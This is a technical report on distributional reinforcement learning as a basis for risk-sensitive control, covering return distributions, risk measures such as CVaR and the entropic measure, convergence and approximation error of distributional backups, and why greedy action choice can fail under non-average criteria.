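# Distributional reinforcement learning as a basis for risk-sensitive control

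## Returns, policies and ways of being averse to risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns from experience how to collect reward. The usual aim is to maximize the average total reward, and the usual algorithms estimate only that average. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of the total reward, including how likely a very bad result is. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is the first comprehensive textbook on the subject.

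The extra information in the return distribution looks valuable where the average is a poor guide. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A doctor may reasonably prefer a milder treatment with a slightly worse typical result. Risk-sensitive control searches for policies that do well by a criterion reflecting such preferences. How much the return distribution helps depends on the criterion.

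### The decision process

The standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state x, chooses an action a, receives a reward r, and moves to a new state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a). These probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier, which is the Markov property. The return is the total reward from a given moment on:

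G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum of discounted rewards is finite even if the process never ends. In tasks with a fixed number of steps (the horizon), γ is often 1.

A workshop has one machine. In each period the owner can run it gently, which earns 5 with no risk of damage, or run it hard, which earns 8 but has an even chance of breaking it at the end of the period. A broken machine earns nothing from then on. We set γ = ½, which discounts the future steeply but keeps the arithmetic short.

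A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2024) describes three classes, each containing the next. A history-dependent policy may use everything seen so far, including the rewards already collected. A Markov policy uses only the current state, though its rule may change between steps. A stationary Markov policy uses the same rule at every step. "Always run hard" is stationary. "Run gently three times, then hard" is Markov but not stationary. "Run hard until discounted earnings reach 12, then gently" is history-dependent but not Markov, because the machine's state does not include its past earnings.

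### The Bellman equation, and why the current state is enough for the average

Write V^π(x) for the expected return from state x under a stationary policy π. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V^π(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) Σₓ′ p(x′ | x, a) [r(x, a, x′) + γV^π(x′)]

The expected return from here is the expected next reward plus the discounted expected return from wherever the agent lands. Solving this equation is policy evaluation, which works out how a fixed policy performs. Control, the search for the best policy, replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum:

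V*(x) = maxₐ Σₓ′ p(x′ | x, a) [r(x, a, x′) + γV*(x′)]

For the working machine, always running gently gives V = 5 + ½V, so V = 10. Always running hard gives V = 8 + ½ · ½ · V, since the machine survives only half the time, so V = 32/3, or about 10.67. Running gently once and hard afterwards gives less than this, 5 + ½ · 32/3, or about 10.33. The value 32/3 therefore solves the control equation, and running hard maximises the average. A more patient owner, with γ = 0.9, would run the machine gently, because gentle running is then worth 50 and hard running about 14.5.

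In both cases the best policy is stationary. Suppose that after t steps the agent has collected a discounted amount c. The total will be c + γᵗG′, where G′ is the return from the current state on, and its average is c + γᵗE[G′]. The agent's next action cannot change c, so c does not affect which action is best. By the Markov property, the values of E[G′] that the agent can still achieve depend only on the current state. If the process has no fixed end, the problem from that state on is also the same whenever the agent reaches it, so the agent can use the same rule at every step. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state the theorem under continuity and compactness conditions, which every process with finitely many states and actions meets.

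With a fixed horizon, the best action in a state can depend on the time remaining. Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a grid on which an agent has 30 steps to reach a goal beside a cliff, in a wind that sends 30% of its moves in a wrong direction. With three steps left and the goal out of reach, the best policy keeps away from the edge on squares where it would have headed for the goal earlier. This policy is Markov but not stationary, although adding the time remaining to the state makes it stationary.

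The argument depends on the average of a sum being equal to the sum of the averages, a property that most other criteria lack.

### Objectives other than the average

Running the machine hard earns a total of 8 with probability ½, 12 with probability ¼, 14 with probability ⅛, and so on towards 16. Running it gently earns exactly 10. Running it hard has the higher average, but an owner who must repay a debt of 10 would default half the time under that policy. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz make the same point with two lotteries, a 5% chance of 1000 and a sure 50. Both have a mean of 50, and most people take the sure amount.

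There are several ways to express such a preference as a number, and we can compare them using one lottery. Let the return be 0 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ½ and 16 with probability ¼, which gives a mean of 6.

**Expected utility of return.** This criterion scores the return G by E[u(G)], where u is an increasing function. If u is concave, so that each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, the criterion is risk-averse. With u(G) = √G, the lottery scores ¼ · 0 + ½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 = 2. This score has no meaning on its own, so it is common to convert it back into units of reward using the certainty equivalent, u⁻¹(E[u(G)]), which is the sure return with the same utility. Here it is 4, so an agent with this utility would accept a sure return a third below the lottery's mean in place of the lottery.

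Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified expected utility in 1944 by proving that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The contested axiom is independence, which requires that if B is at least as good as A, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions does not reverse the order. People often violate it. In the version of the Allais paradox that Marthe gives, most people prefer a sure 10 million dollars to a 90% chance of 15 million, yet prefer a 9% chance of 15 million to a 10% chance of 10 million. The second pair is the first pair diluted with a 90% chance of nothing, so no utility function fits both choices. Whether one blames the people or the axiom, some widely used risk criteria are not expected utilities.

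**The entropic risk measure.** This is the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility:

(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)]

The entropic risk measure is risk-averse when λ is negative and risk-seeking when λ is positive, and it approaches the mean as λ goes to 0. For the lottery it equals 4.53 at λ = −0.1 and 1.35 at λ = −1, and it approaches the worst outcome, 0, as λ decreases further. If the return is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(λG)] = exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), and the measure is exactly μ + λσ²/2. (*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) omits the factor ½ and gives μ + λσ².) For other distributions, the same expression approximates the measure when λ is close to 0. The lottery has variance 36, so at λ = −0.1 the approximation gives 4.2, while the exact value is 4.53.

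Unlike most utilities, the exponential has the same aversion to risk, measured by −u″/u′, at every level of wealth. Adding a sure bonus of c to every lottery raises each one's entropic measure by exactly c and does not change how they rank. A practical drawback is that the parameter λ is hard to interpret and depends on the units of reward. An agent rewarded in cents needs a λ one hundredth as large to behave as it would with rewards in dollars.

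**CVaR.** Conditional value-at-risk at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The formal definition uses the value-at-risk, VaR, which is a quantile of the return: VaR at level τ is the return that marks off the worst fraction τ. CVaR averages these quantiles from 0 up to α:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(G) dτ

At α = ½, the worst half of the lottery consists of the ¼ probability of 0 and half of the ½ probability of 4, so CVaR is 2. At α = 1 it is the mean, 6, and as α goes to 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. For continuous distributions, CVaR equals the average of G given that G is at or below its α-quantile, and it is often defined that way. That definition fails for this lottery because outcomes at or below the median, 4, have a total probability of ¾ instead of ½, and their average is 2.67.

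Another form of the same quantity turns out to matter a great deal for control. CVaR is the largest value, over all thresholds τ, of

τ − (1/α) E[max(τ − G, 0)]

and the maximum occurs at the α-quantile. With τ = 4 the lottery gives 4 − 2 · (¼ · 4) = 2, as before. For a fixed threshold this is an expected utility, with a penalty proportional to any shortfall below τ. The threshold itself, however, depends on the distribution of the return.

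CVaR is popular because it accounts for how bad the outcomes below the quantile are, which VaR doesn't measure. Banking regulators replaced VaR with CVaR in the Basel III accords. CVaR also scales with the currency unit, and the CVaR of two pooled positions is never worse than the sum of their separate CVaRs. It is also called expected shortfall, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and superquantile as synonyms. Sign conventions vary too. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write the entropic measure with a positive parameter for aversion and CVaR as a loss, while Rigter works with costs, so the bad tail is the upper one. In this report, higher returns and higher scores are always better.

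**Distortion risk measures.** CVaR gives equal weight to every quantile below α and none to those above. A distortion risk measure allows any weighting. Take an increasing function β with β(0) = 0 and β(1) = 1, and compute

∫₀¹ β′(τ) F⁻¹(τ) dτ

where F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile of the return. With β(τ) = τ this is the mean, and with β(τ) = min(τ/α, 1) it is CVaR. A concave β puts more weight on low quantiles and is risk-averse. For instance, β(τ) = 2τ − τ² changes the lottery's probabilities from ¼, ½, ¼ to 7/16, 8/16, 1/16, for a score of 3. This is also the average of the worse of two independent draws.

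An agent can estimate the same integral by drawing τ uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the quantile at β⁻¹(τ), which for CVaR is ατ. Marthe and colleagues describe this sampling with β, although their own formula requires β⁻¹, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing algorithms.

| Objective | Score of the lottery, in units of reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | 6 |
| Entropic risk measure, λ = −0.1 | 4.53 |
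| Certainty equivalent for u(G) = √G | 4 |
| Distortion with β(τ) = 2τ − τ² | 3 |
| CVaR at α = ½ | 2 |

The order of the rows depends on the parameters chosen, so it doesn't show which family is more cautious. A utility function transforms only the outcomes, whereas a distortion changes only their probabilities, reweighting them according to the rank of the outcomes. For the machine, CVaR at α = ½ is 8 for always running hard and 10 for always running gently, which reverses the ranking by the mean.

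### Utility of the whole return and utility of each reward

Applying the concave function to each reward as it arrives and maximising the expected sum is a different objective, and it need not express aversion to risk. It is easier to solve because the result is an ordinary Markov decision process with different rewards, so the Bellman equation holds and a stationary Markov policy suffices.

Suppose utility is the square root and rewards are not discounted. One agent receives a single reward of 4, and another receives four rewards of 1. Both returns are 4, so the utility of the return is √4 = 2 for both agents. The per-step criterion, which sums the utilities of the individual rewards, gives √4 = 2 for the first agent and 4 · √1 = 4 for the second. Both reward streams are certain, and the per-step criterion ranks the second higher because its rewards are spread over time.

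This preference for smoothness can outweigh an obvious risk. Suppose the second agent receives its four rewards of 1 with probability ¾, and nothing otherwise. Its return is then either 4 or 0, while the first agent's is always 4, so the second agent does no better under any increasing utility of the return. Yet its expected per-step sum is ¾ · 4 = 3, still higher than the first agent's 2.

The two criteria agree when at most one reward in an episode is nonzero, as in a game scored only at the end, provided there is no discounting and u(0) = 0. In other cases, a designer who wants caution about totals has to apply u to the total. Rigter grants that a related method, adding large penalties for bad events, can produce some caution. But the penalties make it harder to design rewards and to tell what the agent is ultimately optimising.

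### Static and dynamic risk

A static objective applies the risk measure once, to the distribution of the whole return as seen from the start. For example, the CVaR of a year's total profit is a static objective, no matter how many decisions are made during the year.

A dynamic objective applies the risk measure at every step, to the immediate reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, write it as V_h(x) = maxₐ ρ[r(x, a) + V_{h+1}(X′)], where ρ is the risk measure, h is the step and X′ is the random next state.

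The dynamic version has a Bellman-style recursion by construction, but for CVaR it generally gives a different number from the static version. The objectives in the table are all static, which is usually what people mean by the risk of a plan.

For a fixed policy, each of these scores can be calculated from the return distribution in the same way as for the lottery. Control is harder because the agent must compare policies, and it may have to consider far more of them than when maximising the average return. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that for VaR or CVaR there may be no optimal policy that is stationary or deterministic. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* that earlier distributional methods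 of dynamic programming, which solves Bellman-type equations step by step, could optimise only the expected utilities that classic methods already could.

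## What distributional updates compute for a fixed policy

To score a policy by its CVaR or by a nonlinear utility, we first need its return distribution. For a fixed policy, this distribution obeys a recursion much like the Bellman equation for expected returns, and an algorithm can solve it the same way, by updating an initial guess until it converges. The corresponding update for control, which also chooses the actions, has weaker convergence guarantees.

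### The distributional Bellman equation

Write G^π(x) for the random return from state x under a stationary policy π. It satisfies

G^π(x) =ᴰ R + γG^π(X′)

where R is the next reward, X′ is the next state, and =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Taking the average of both sides gives back the ordinary Bellman equation. In terms of η^π(x), the distribution of the return from x, the equation reads

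η^π(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) Σₓ′ p(x′ | x, a) · Law[r(x, a, x′) + γG′], with G′ drawn from η^π(x′)

where Law[·] stands for the distribution of the quantity in brackets. To work out the right-hand side, take the return distribution at each possible next state, multiply every outcome by γ, add the reward, and mix the results in proportion to the probabilities of getting there. Mixing is different from averaging. If two equally likely next states have sure returns of 0 and 10, the average is 5, but the mixture is an even chance of 0 or 10.

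The distributional Bellman operator applies the right-hand side to any set of guessed distributions, one for each state. Each application is a backup.

In the workshop example, the owner who always runs the machine hard earns 8 per period with an even chance of a breakdown, and γ = ½. The return from a broken machine is 0, and we initially guess that the return from a working machine is also 0.

- **First backup.** Half of 0 is 0, and adding the reward gives 8. This holds whether or not the machine breaks, so the new guess is a sure 8.
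- **Second backup.** With probability ½ the machine breaks and the return is 8 + ½ · 0 = 8. With probability ½ it survives and the return is 8 + ½ · 8 = 12. The new guess is an even chance of 8 or 12.

A third backup gives 8 with probability ½, 12 with probability ¼ and 14 with probability ¼. In the true distribution, the probabilities keep halving as the returns rise towards 16. Each backup therefore gives one more return its correct probability and puts all the remaining probability on the next return. Applying the backup to the true distribution leaves it unchanged.

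### Why repeated backups reach the true distribution

To say how fast the guesses improve, we need a distance between distributions. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average gap between their quantile functions:

W₁(F, F̃) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(τ) − F̃⁻¹(τ)| dτ

Equivalently, it is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the machine example, the distance from the true distribution is 10.67 for the initial guess, then 2.67, 0.67 and 0.17 after one, two and three backups.

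Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) proved in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that backing up two sets of guesses multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance between them, over all states, by at most γ. Adding the same reward to both leaves their distance unchanged, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Mixing over next states cannot raise it above the largest distance among the components. The machine's error is multiplied by ¼ instead of ½ because half the probability leads to the broken state, where the guess was right from the start.

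A map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. The true return distribution is a fixed point, so the backups converge to it. After k backups, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. At γ = 0.99, a hundredfold reduction may take 459 backups. With a fixed horizon of H steps and no discounting, the factor is 1 and this argument fails, but H backups from the last step to the first give the exact return distribution.

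Whether the operator is a contraction depends on the choice of distance. Total variation distance measures only how much probability two distributions do not share, so it is 1 between a certain return of 0 and a certain return of 1, and it is still 1 after both are discounted. Chung and Sobel proved in 1987 that the operator is not a contraction in this distance, and Bellemare and colleagues add that similar results hold for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Kolmogorov distance. The operator does contract in the Cramér distance, which is based on the squared gap between cumulative distribution functions, but only by a factor of √γ, a result that *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning and Freedman's Inequality* (2024) cites from the textbook by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland.

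The recursion is much older than the contraction result. Bellemare and colleagues trace work on return distributions to Jaquette in 1973 and Sobel in 1982. Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, credit Morimura and colleagues with introducing the operator in 2010, using cumulative distribution functions. Morimura's group wanted risk-sensitive algorithms, whereas Bellemare and colleagues used the distribution to improve ordinary learning. Their agent set new records on several Atari games, but it still chose the action with the highest average return, so those scores are not evidence about risk-sensitive control.

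### Why some approximation is unavoidable

The machine's distribution is unusual in gaining only one outcome per backup. If the reward at each step is 0 or 1 with equal probability and γ = ½, each backup doubles the number of possible returns, so there are more than a billion after 30 backups. Achab and Neu show that, in general, one backup can multiply the number of outcomes by the number of state-action pairs. The limiting distribution may also be continuous. In this 0-or-1 example, it is uniform between 0 and 2.

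Practical algorithms therefore follow each backup with a projection, which replaces the result with a nearby distribution described by only N numbers. Most use one of two kinds of projection.

The categorical algorithm fixes a grid of N possible returns and learns a probability for each. When a backup produces a return between two grid points, the projection splits its probability between them, giving more to the nearer one. On a grid with spacing 4, for example, half the probability of 14 goes to 12 and half to 16. This split preserves the mean as long as all returns lie within the grid. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies this rule, originally a heuristic, as the projection to the nearest distribution on the grid in Cramér distance. Backup and projection together are still a contraction in that distance, and *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional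 Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) notes that their fixed point converges to the true distribution as the grid becomes finer.

The quantile algorithm fixes the probabilities at 1/N each and learns the locations. It places them at the quantiles of levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N), ..., (2N − 1)/(2N), which minimises the 1-Wasserstein distance. The algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the range of returns. With N = 1 it keeps only the median, so it does not reduce to the ordinary Bellman equation.

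An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn from sampled transitions, but *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) points out that stochastic gradient descent cannot in general minimise a Wasserstein distance. Quantile regression avoids this problem by moving the current estimate of the τ-quantile up by an amount proportional to τ when a sampled return lies above it, and down by an amount proportional to 1 − τ when the return lies below it. These movements balance when a fraction τ of the samples lies below the estimate.

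If the owner always runs the machine hard, we can work out the fixed points by hand. Where a quantile is not unique, we take the lowest value.

| Representation | Returns and their probabilities | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8 (½), 12 (¼), 14 (⅛), 15 (1/16), … | 10.67 | 8.13 |
| Categorical, grid 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 | 8 (½), 12 (⅓), 16 (⅙) | 10.67 | 8.89 |
| Quantile, N = 4 | 8, 8, 12, 14 (¼ each) | 10.50 | 6.75 |

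The categorical version gets the mean right but overstates the variance, because splitting probability spreads it out. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) reports the same effect on a longer chain. The quantile version loses the highest returns, so its mean and variance are both too low.

### Which scores need no distribution

These errors would remain even with perfect knowledge of the environment, because the N numbers stored for the next states do not determine the N numbers for the current state. Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if one can calculate their values at a state from the reward, the discount factor and the same statistics at the next states, using a formula that works for every decision process.

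The mean is Bellman closed on its own. The mean and the second moment are closed together, because

E[(r + γG′)²] = r² + 2rγE[G′] + γ²E[G′²]

For the machine, the next return G′ is 0 with probability ½, so its mean is 16/3. The second moment M of G satisfies M = 64 + 8 · 16/3 + M/8, so M ≈ 121.9. Subtracting the square of G's mean gives the exact variance in the table, 8.13, without representing the return distribution. The same method gives the first K moments for any K.

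Exponential utilities also have a recursion when there is no discounting, since exp(λ(r + G′)) = exp(λr) · exp(λG′). With discounting, the second factor becomes exp(λγG′), so the parameter changes from λ to λγ at the next state and λγ² at the one after. No finite set of exponentials is closed under this recursion, although a program can still work backwards over a fixed horizon, using the parameter λγᵗ at step t. Rowland and colleagues proved that, with discounting, moments are essentially the only finite Bellman-closed sets among statistics of the form E[h(G)]. Without discounting, these sets can also include exponentials and their products with powers of G, and Marthe and colleagues write out the recursion.

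Two distributions can have the same mean and variance but different tails. An even chance of −1 or 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does a 10% chance of −3 with a 90% chance of ⅓. But CVaR at α = 0.1 is −1 for the first distribution and −3 for the second.

Quantiles are not Bellman closed. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the median. Suppose two next states are equally likely. From the first, the return is 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, so its median is 1. From the second, the return is 0 with probability 0.6 and k with probability 0.4, where k lies between 0 and 1, so its median is 0. The median of the mixture is k, which cannot be computed from the two medians. Cho and colleagues also argue that no finite set of statistics containing a quantile is Bellman closed. They assume that the other statistics vary continuously with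 the distribution, since otherwise a contrived code could pack an entire distribution into one real number.

Marthe and colleagues write only that quantiles and CVaR are not known to belong to any Bellman-closed set. For CVaR, the difficulty is that its values at the next states do not determine its value before the transition. The lottery used earlier to compare objectives (0 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ½ and 16 with probability ¼) has the same CVaR at α = ½ as a sure return of 2. Suppose the agent is equally likely to reach either of two states, and the first has a sure return of 20. If the second has a sure return of 2, CVaR at α = ½ before the transition is 2. If the second offers the lottery instead, the worst half of outcomes is the whole lottery, so CVaR is the lottery's mean, 6.

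More generally, suppose the agent reaches a state with return G with probability p, and otherwise receives a return larger than any value G can take. If p is at least α, the CVaR of the mixture at level α equals the CVaR of G at level α/p. As p varies from α to 1, α/p takes every value from α to 1. The statistics stored for G would have to determine G's CVaR at all of these levels, which a fixed, finite set of continuously varying statistics cannot do.

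The worst possible return, which CVaR approaches as α goes to 0, is an exception. Cho and colleagues show that it has its own recursion, in which the worst return from a state is the minimum, over the possible next states, of the reward plus the discounted worst return from there. This works when the transition probabilities are known, but a few sampled transitions can't give an unbiased estimate of the minimum.

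When a set of statistics is not closed, an algorithm has to turn the statistics back into a full distribution before each backup. Quantile methods do this by treating the N quantiles as N equally likely returns. Rowland and colleagues found that doing the same with expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median, makes the estimated spread shrink with each backup until almost none is left. The spread stayed accurate when they solved, at every backup, for a set of returns whose expectiles matched the stored ones, which takes more computation. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still names the lack of closure as a limitation of quantile methods, including implicit quantile networks, which can output a quantile at any level. The alternatives it lists include learning expectiles and quantiles together, and learning a set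 of sample returns directly.

### How large the errors can be

Marthe and colleagues bound the error of the quantile method for tasks with H steps and no discounting. Let Δ be the length of the interval that contains all possible returns. One projection moves a distribution by at most Δ/(2N) in Wasserstein distance. (They attribute this figure to Rowland and colleagues, whose lemma gives the looser Δ/N, but the smaller one is correct.) Backups do not enlarge errors that are already there, so H projections add up to at most HΔ/(2N). The error in the policy's score is then at most

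L · H · Δ/(2N)

where L is the steepest slope of the utility function u or, for a distortion risk measure, of the function β. For CVaR, β(τ) = min(τ/α, 1), so L = 1/α. That is 4 at α = 0.25 and 10 at α = 0.1.

Marthe and colleagues tested the bound on a single-action chain of 70 steps, where each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The exact distribution is easy to compute because, without discounting, the number of possible totals grows by only one per step. With N = 1000, the bound on the Wasserstein distance was about twice the measured error. The errors in CVaR grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound predicts, but were small enough that the researchers rescaled the bound by a factor of 5 to show the two together.

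So the bound has about the right shape, at least on this chain, but it guarantees little. At α = 0.1 it equals 10 · 70 · 70/2000 = 24.5, while the CVaR is about 28. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take 24,500 quantiles.

The corresponding bound for discounted tasks is even weaker. Rowland and colleagues show that, with K quantiles and rewards between −R and R, the average error over the quantiles is at most 2R(5 − 2γ)/((1 − γ)²K). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and K = 200, this is 302, although every return lies between −100 and 100. They report that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice, so the evidence for the method at this scale comes more from experiments than from the bound.

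The factor 1/α matters most for anyone who cares about rare disasters. With 200 quantiles, the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.01 uses only two of them. The lowest quantile has level 1/400, and a loss rarer than that may not be reflected in any quantile. Rowland and colleagues use a rare gain to show that quantile methods can get the mean wrong, and the same construction works with a loss. If a policy loses 1000 with probability 1/800 and otherwise returns 0, all 200 quantiles are 0, so the estimated CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0, while the true value is −125.

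Adding quantiles fixes this for CVaR at any given α, since the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It need not fix the error in value-at-risk, which is a single quantile. Rowland and colleagues construct, for every odd K, a process in which the true median is 0 and the learned median is −γ. The quantile function jumps at the median, so a tiny error in the probabilities is enough to put the estimate on the wrong side of the jump. CVaR averages over many quantiles, so such a jump has little effect on it.

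For expected utilities, the bound is useful only if the slope of u is limited. The slope of u(x) = x² grows with x. Sure returns of M and M + 0.01 are 0.01 apart in Wasserstein distance, but their squares differ by about 0.02M, which grows without limit as M does. Closeness in Wasserstein distance therefore gives no uniform guarantee for this utility. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, returns are bounded too, which limits the slope of x². But Ávila Pires and colleagues assume only that the average size of the rewards is bounded, which allows arbitrarily large returns. The square root is instead infinitely steep at 0, so mistaking a sure return of 0 for 0.01 changes its utility by 0.1.

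### One distribution, many scores

The return distribution is worth computing when we want to score the same policy in several ways, or by a criterion that has no recursion of its own. We have already used the exact distribution for the hard-run machine to compute its CVaR at α = ½, by which gentle running was better. The same distribution gives a CVaR of 9.33 at α = ¾ and a certainty equivalent of 10.48 for u(G) = √G, so an owner with square-root utility would prefer hard running to the sure 10. We can make these comparisons without evaluating the policies again, even if the owner's preferences change later.

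If an owner has already earned a discounted amount c after t periods, the same estimate gives the expected utility of the total, c + γᵗG′, for any c and any utility function u. A recursion for the mean alone could not provide these expected utilities.

### Chance in the environment and ignorance about it

Bellemare and colleagues stress that the return distribution describes the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not the agent's uncertainty about the environment. The two are easy to confuse because both take the form of a probability distribution over returns. In 1998, Dearden and colleagues had used distributions over values to represent uncertainty about the environment.

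Suppose the owner does not know how fragile the machine is, and thinks breakdown probabilities of ¼ and ¾ per period are equally likely. Putting the average, ½, into the distributional Bellman equation gives the wrong answer, because a machine that survives its first period is more likely to be the sturdy kind. The chance of surviving two periods is (9/16 + 1/16)/2 = 5/16, whereas the equation would use ¼.

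Experience also affects the two kinds of uncertainty differently. If the breakdown probability is ½, watching a million machines will not narrow the return distribution, but it will remove nearly all doubt about what that distribution is. With little experience, the estimated distribution can be narrow and wrong. For example, one machine in 32 survives its first five periods of hard running, and an agent that had seen only those five periods would estimate a certain return of 16, with no risk by any of the measures above.

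## Why knowing the distribution does not pick the best action

Distributional evaluation scores one policy at a time. One could in principle evaluate every policy and keep the best, but even with 10 actions in each of 100 states there are 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic stationary policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this search by choosing the best action separately in each state. Distributional methods do much the same, according to *Yet another distributional Bellman equation* (Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, 2026). They learn the return distribution of a fixed stationary policy and optimise only when picking the action whose distribution scores best. The paper adds that this generally works for problems that the classical theory can already handle, perhaps after enlarging the state. Whether choosing actions this way leads to the best policy depends on properties of the criterion, not on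 how much the agent knows about returns.

### How greedy choice improves the average

Q^π(x, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state x once and then follows policy π. In each state, a greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q^π. In the workshop with γ = ½, running the machine hard once and gently afterwards is worth 8 + ½ · ½ · 10 = 10.5, compared with 10 for always running it gently, so the greedy policy runs it hard. Running it hard in every period is worth 10.67. This value solves the control equation, which has only one solution, so running it hard is optimal.

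The comparison that favoured hard running changed one period, yet the owner went on to change all of them. To see why this is safe for the average, call the old policy π and the greedy one π′. Following π′ for one step and then π is at least as good as following π throughout, whatever the starting state. Following π′ for two steps differs from this only after the first transition, and from there on it is at least as good, whichever state the agent has landed in. It seems to follow that the two-step plan is at least as good from the start, but this holds only if the criterion meets two conditions, which Marthe calls translation and independence:

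- **Past reward (translation).** If one future return scores at least as well as another, it still does after adding the same reward to both.
- **Chance branches (independence).** If one future return scores at least as well as another, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportions, with the returns from other states that the agent might have reached. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's contested axiom again.

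Together they give monotonicity, which means that a better future from each possible next state never makes the whole return worse. With discounting, the ranking of two returns must also stay the same when both are multiplied by γ. The same reasoning then extends to any finite number of steps. If the process never ends, the effect of changes on the score must also shrink to zero as they occur further in the future.

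The average meets all these conditions, because E[r + γG′] = r + γE[G′] and the average of a mixture is the mixture of the averages with the same weights.

A programmer can also run the procedure with a criterion other than the average. Marthe and colleagues write out an idealised version for a fixed horizon. It works backwards from the last step, computing each action's exact return distribution from the distributions kept at the next states. It then scores these distributions by the chosen criterion and keeps only the best one. This finds an optimal policy when the criterion is the average, but with other criteria it can fail on either condition.

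### When past reward changes the best action

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Either way, it then reaches the same state, where it chooses between a sure 4 and a fair gamble between 0 and 10. The agent maximizes the expected square root of its total undiscounted reward.

| Already collected | Expected utility of taking the 4 | Expected utility of gambling |
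|---|---|---|
| 0 | √4 = 2 | ½√0 + ½√10 = 1.58 |
| 10 | √14 = 3.74 | ½√10 + ½√20 = 3.82 |

An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its wealth should choose a certain 4 over an even chance of 0 or 10 if it starts with nothing, but should gamble if it already holds 10. The options are equally good at a starting wealth of 2.25, since √6.25 and the average of √2.25 and √12.25 are both 2.5. Above 2.25, the gamble's higher mean (5 against 4) outweighs its risk, because square-root utility becomes less risk-averse as wealth G grows (−u″/u′ = 1/(2G)).

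A policy that adapts to the first reward has an expected utility of 2.91, compared with 2.87 for always taking the 4 and 2.70 for always gambling. The equivalent sure amounts are 8.46, 8.24 and 7.29. No Markov policy can adapt to the first reward, because the agent chooses in the same state at the same step regardless of what that reward was. Randomising does not help either, because the expected utility of a random choice lies between those of the two actions.

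The loss is small here, about 0.2 units of reward, but the reversal does not depend on the square root. Marthe gives an example with u(G) = G³, in which the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability ⅓ and −1 otherwise. The gamble has lower expected utility than the sure 0 after a first reward of 0 (−⅓ against 0) and higher expected utility after a first reward of 1 (8/3 against 1). The adaptive policy has an expected utility of 4/3, and the best Markov policy has 7/6.

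The way the agent chooses actions can cause a loss even when the best policy is stationary. Suppose the first reward in the square-root example is always 10. Gambling, a stationary policy, is then best. But the idealised procedure scores only the return still to come, for which the 4 looks better (2 against 1.58), so it takes the 4 and gets an expected utility of 3.74 instead of 3.82. An agent that used this procedure to improve the gambling policy would make it worse.

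The return distributions contain what the agent needs for this decision. If its state also recorded the 10 it already held, the agent could add 10 to every outcome and compare the expected square roots. Standard agents do not record past reward in this way. Bellemare and colleagues noticed a side effect of this in the video game Pong, where the exact timing of a reward is unpredictable. Because their agent's state did not include past rewards, the predicted distribution still allowed for a point that the agent had already received.

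When several decisions remain, each one must take into account the reward collected so far. The distribution stored at a later state describes the returns from one particular way of continuing, but the best way to continue may depend on what the agent has already collected. If the agent has collected 10, adding 10 to the stored distribution correctly evaluates the old continuation but need not identify the best one.

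### A recursion for evaluation is not enough

The second moment of the return, E[G²], is easy to evaluate, but greedy action choices may not optimize it. Its recursion uses only the mean and second moment of the return at the next states. Marthe points out that control would require one policy to optimize both, and such a policy may not exist.

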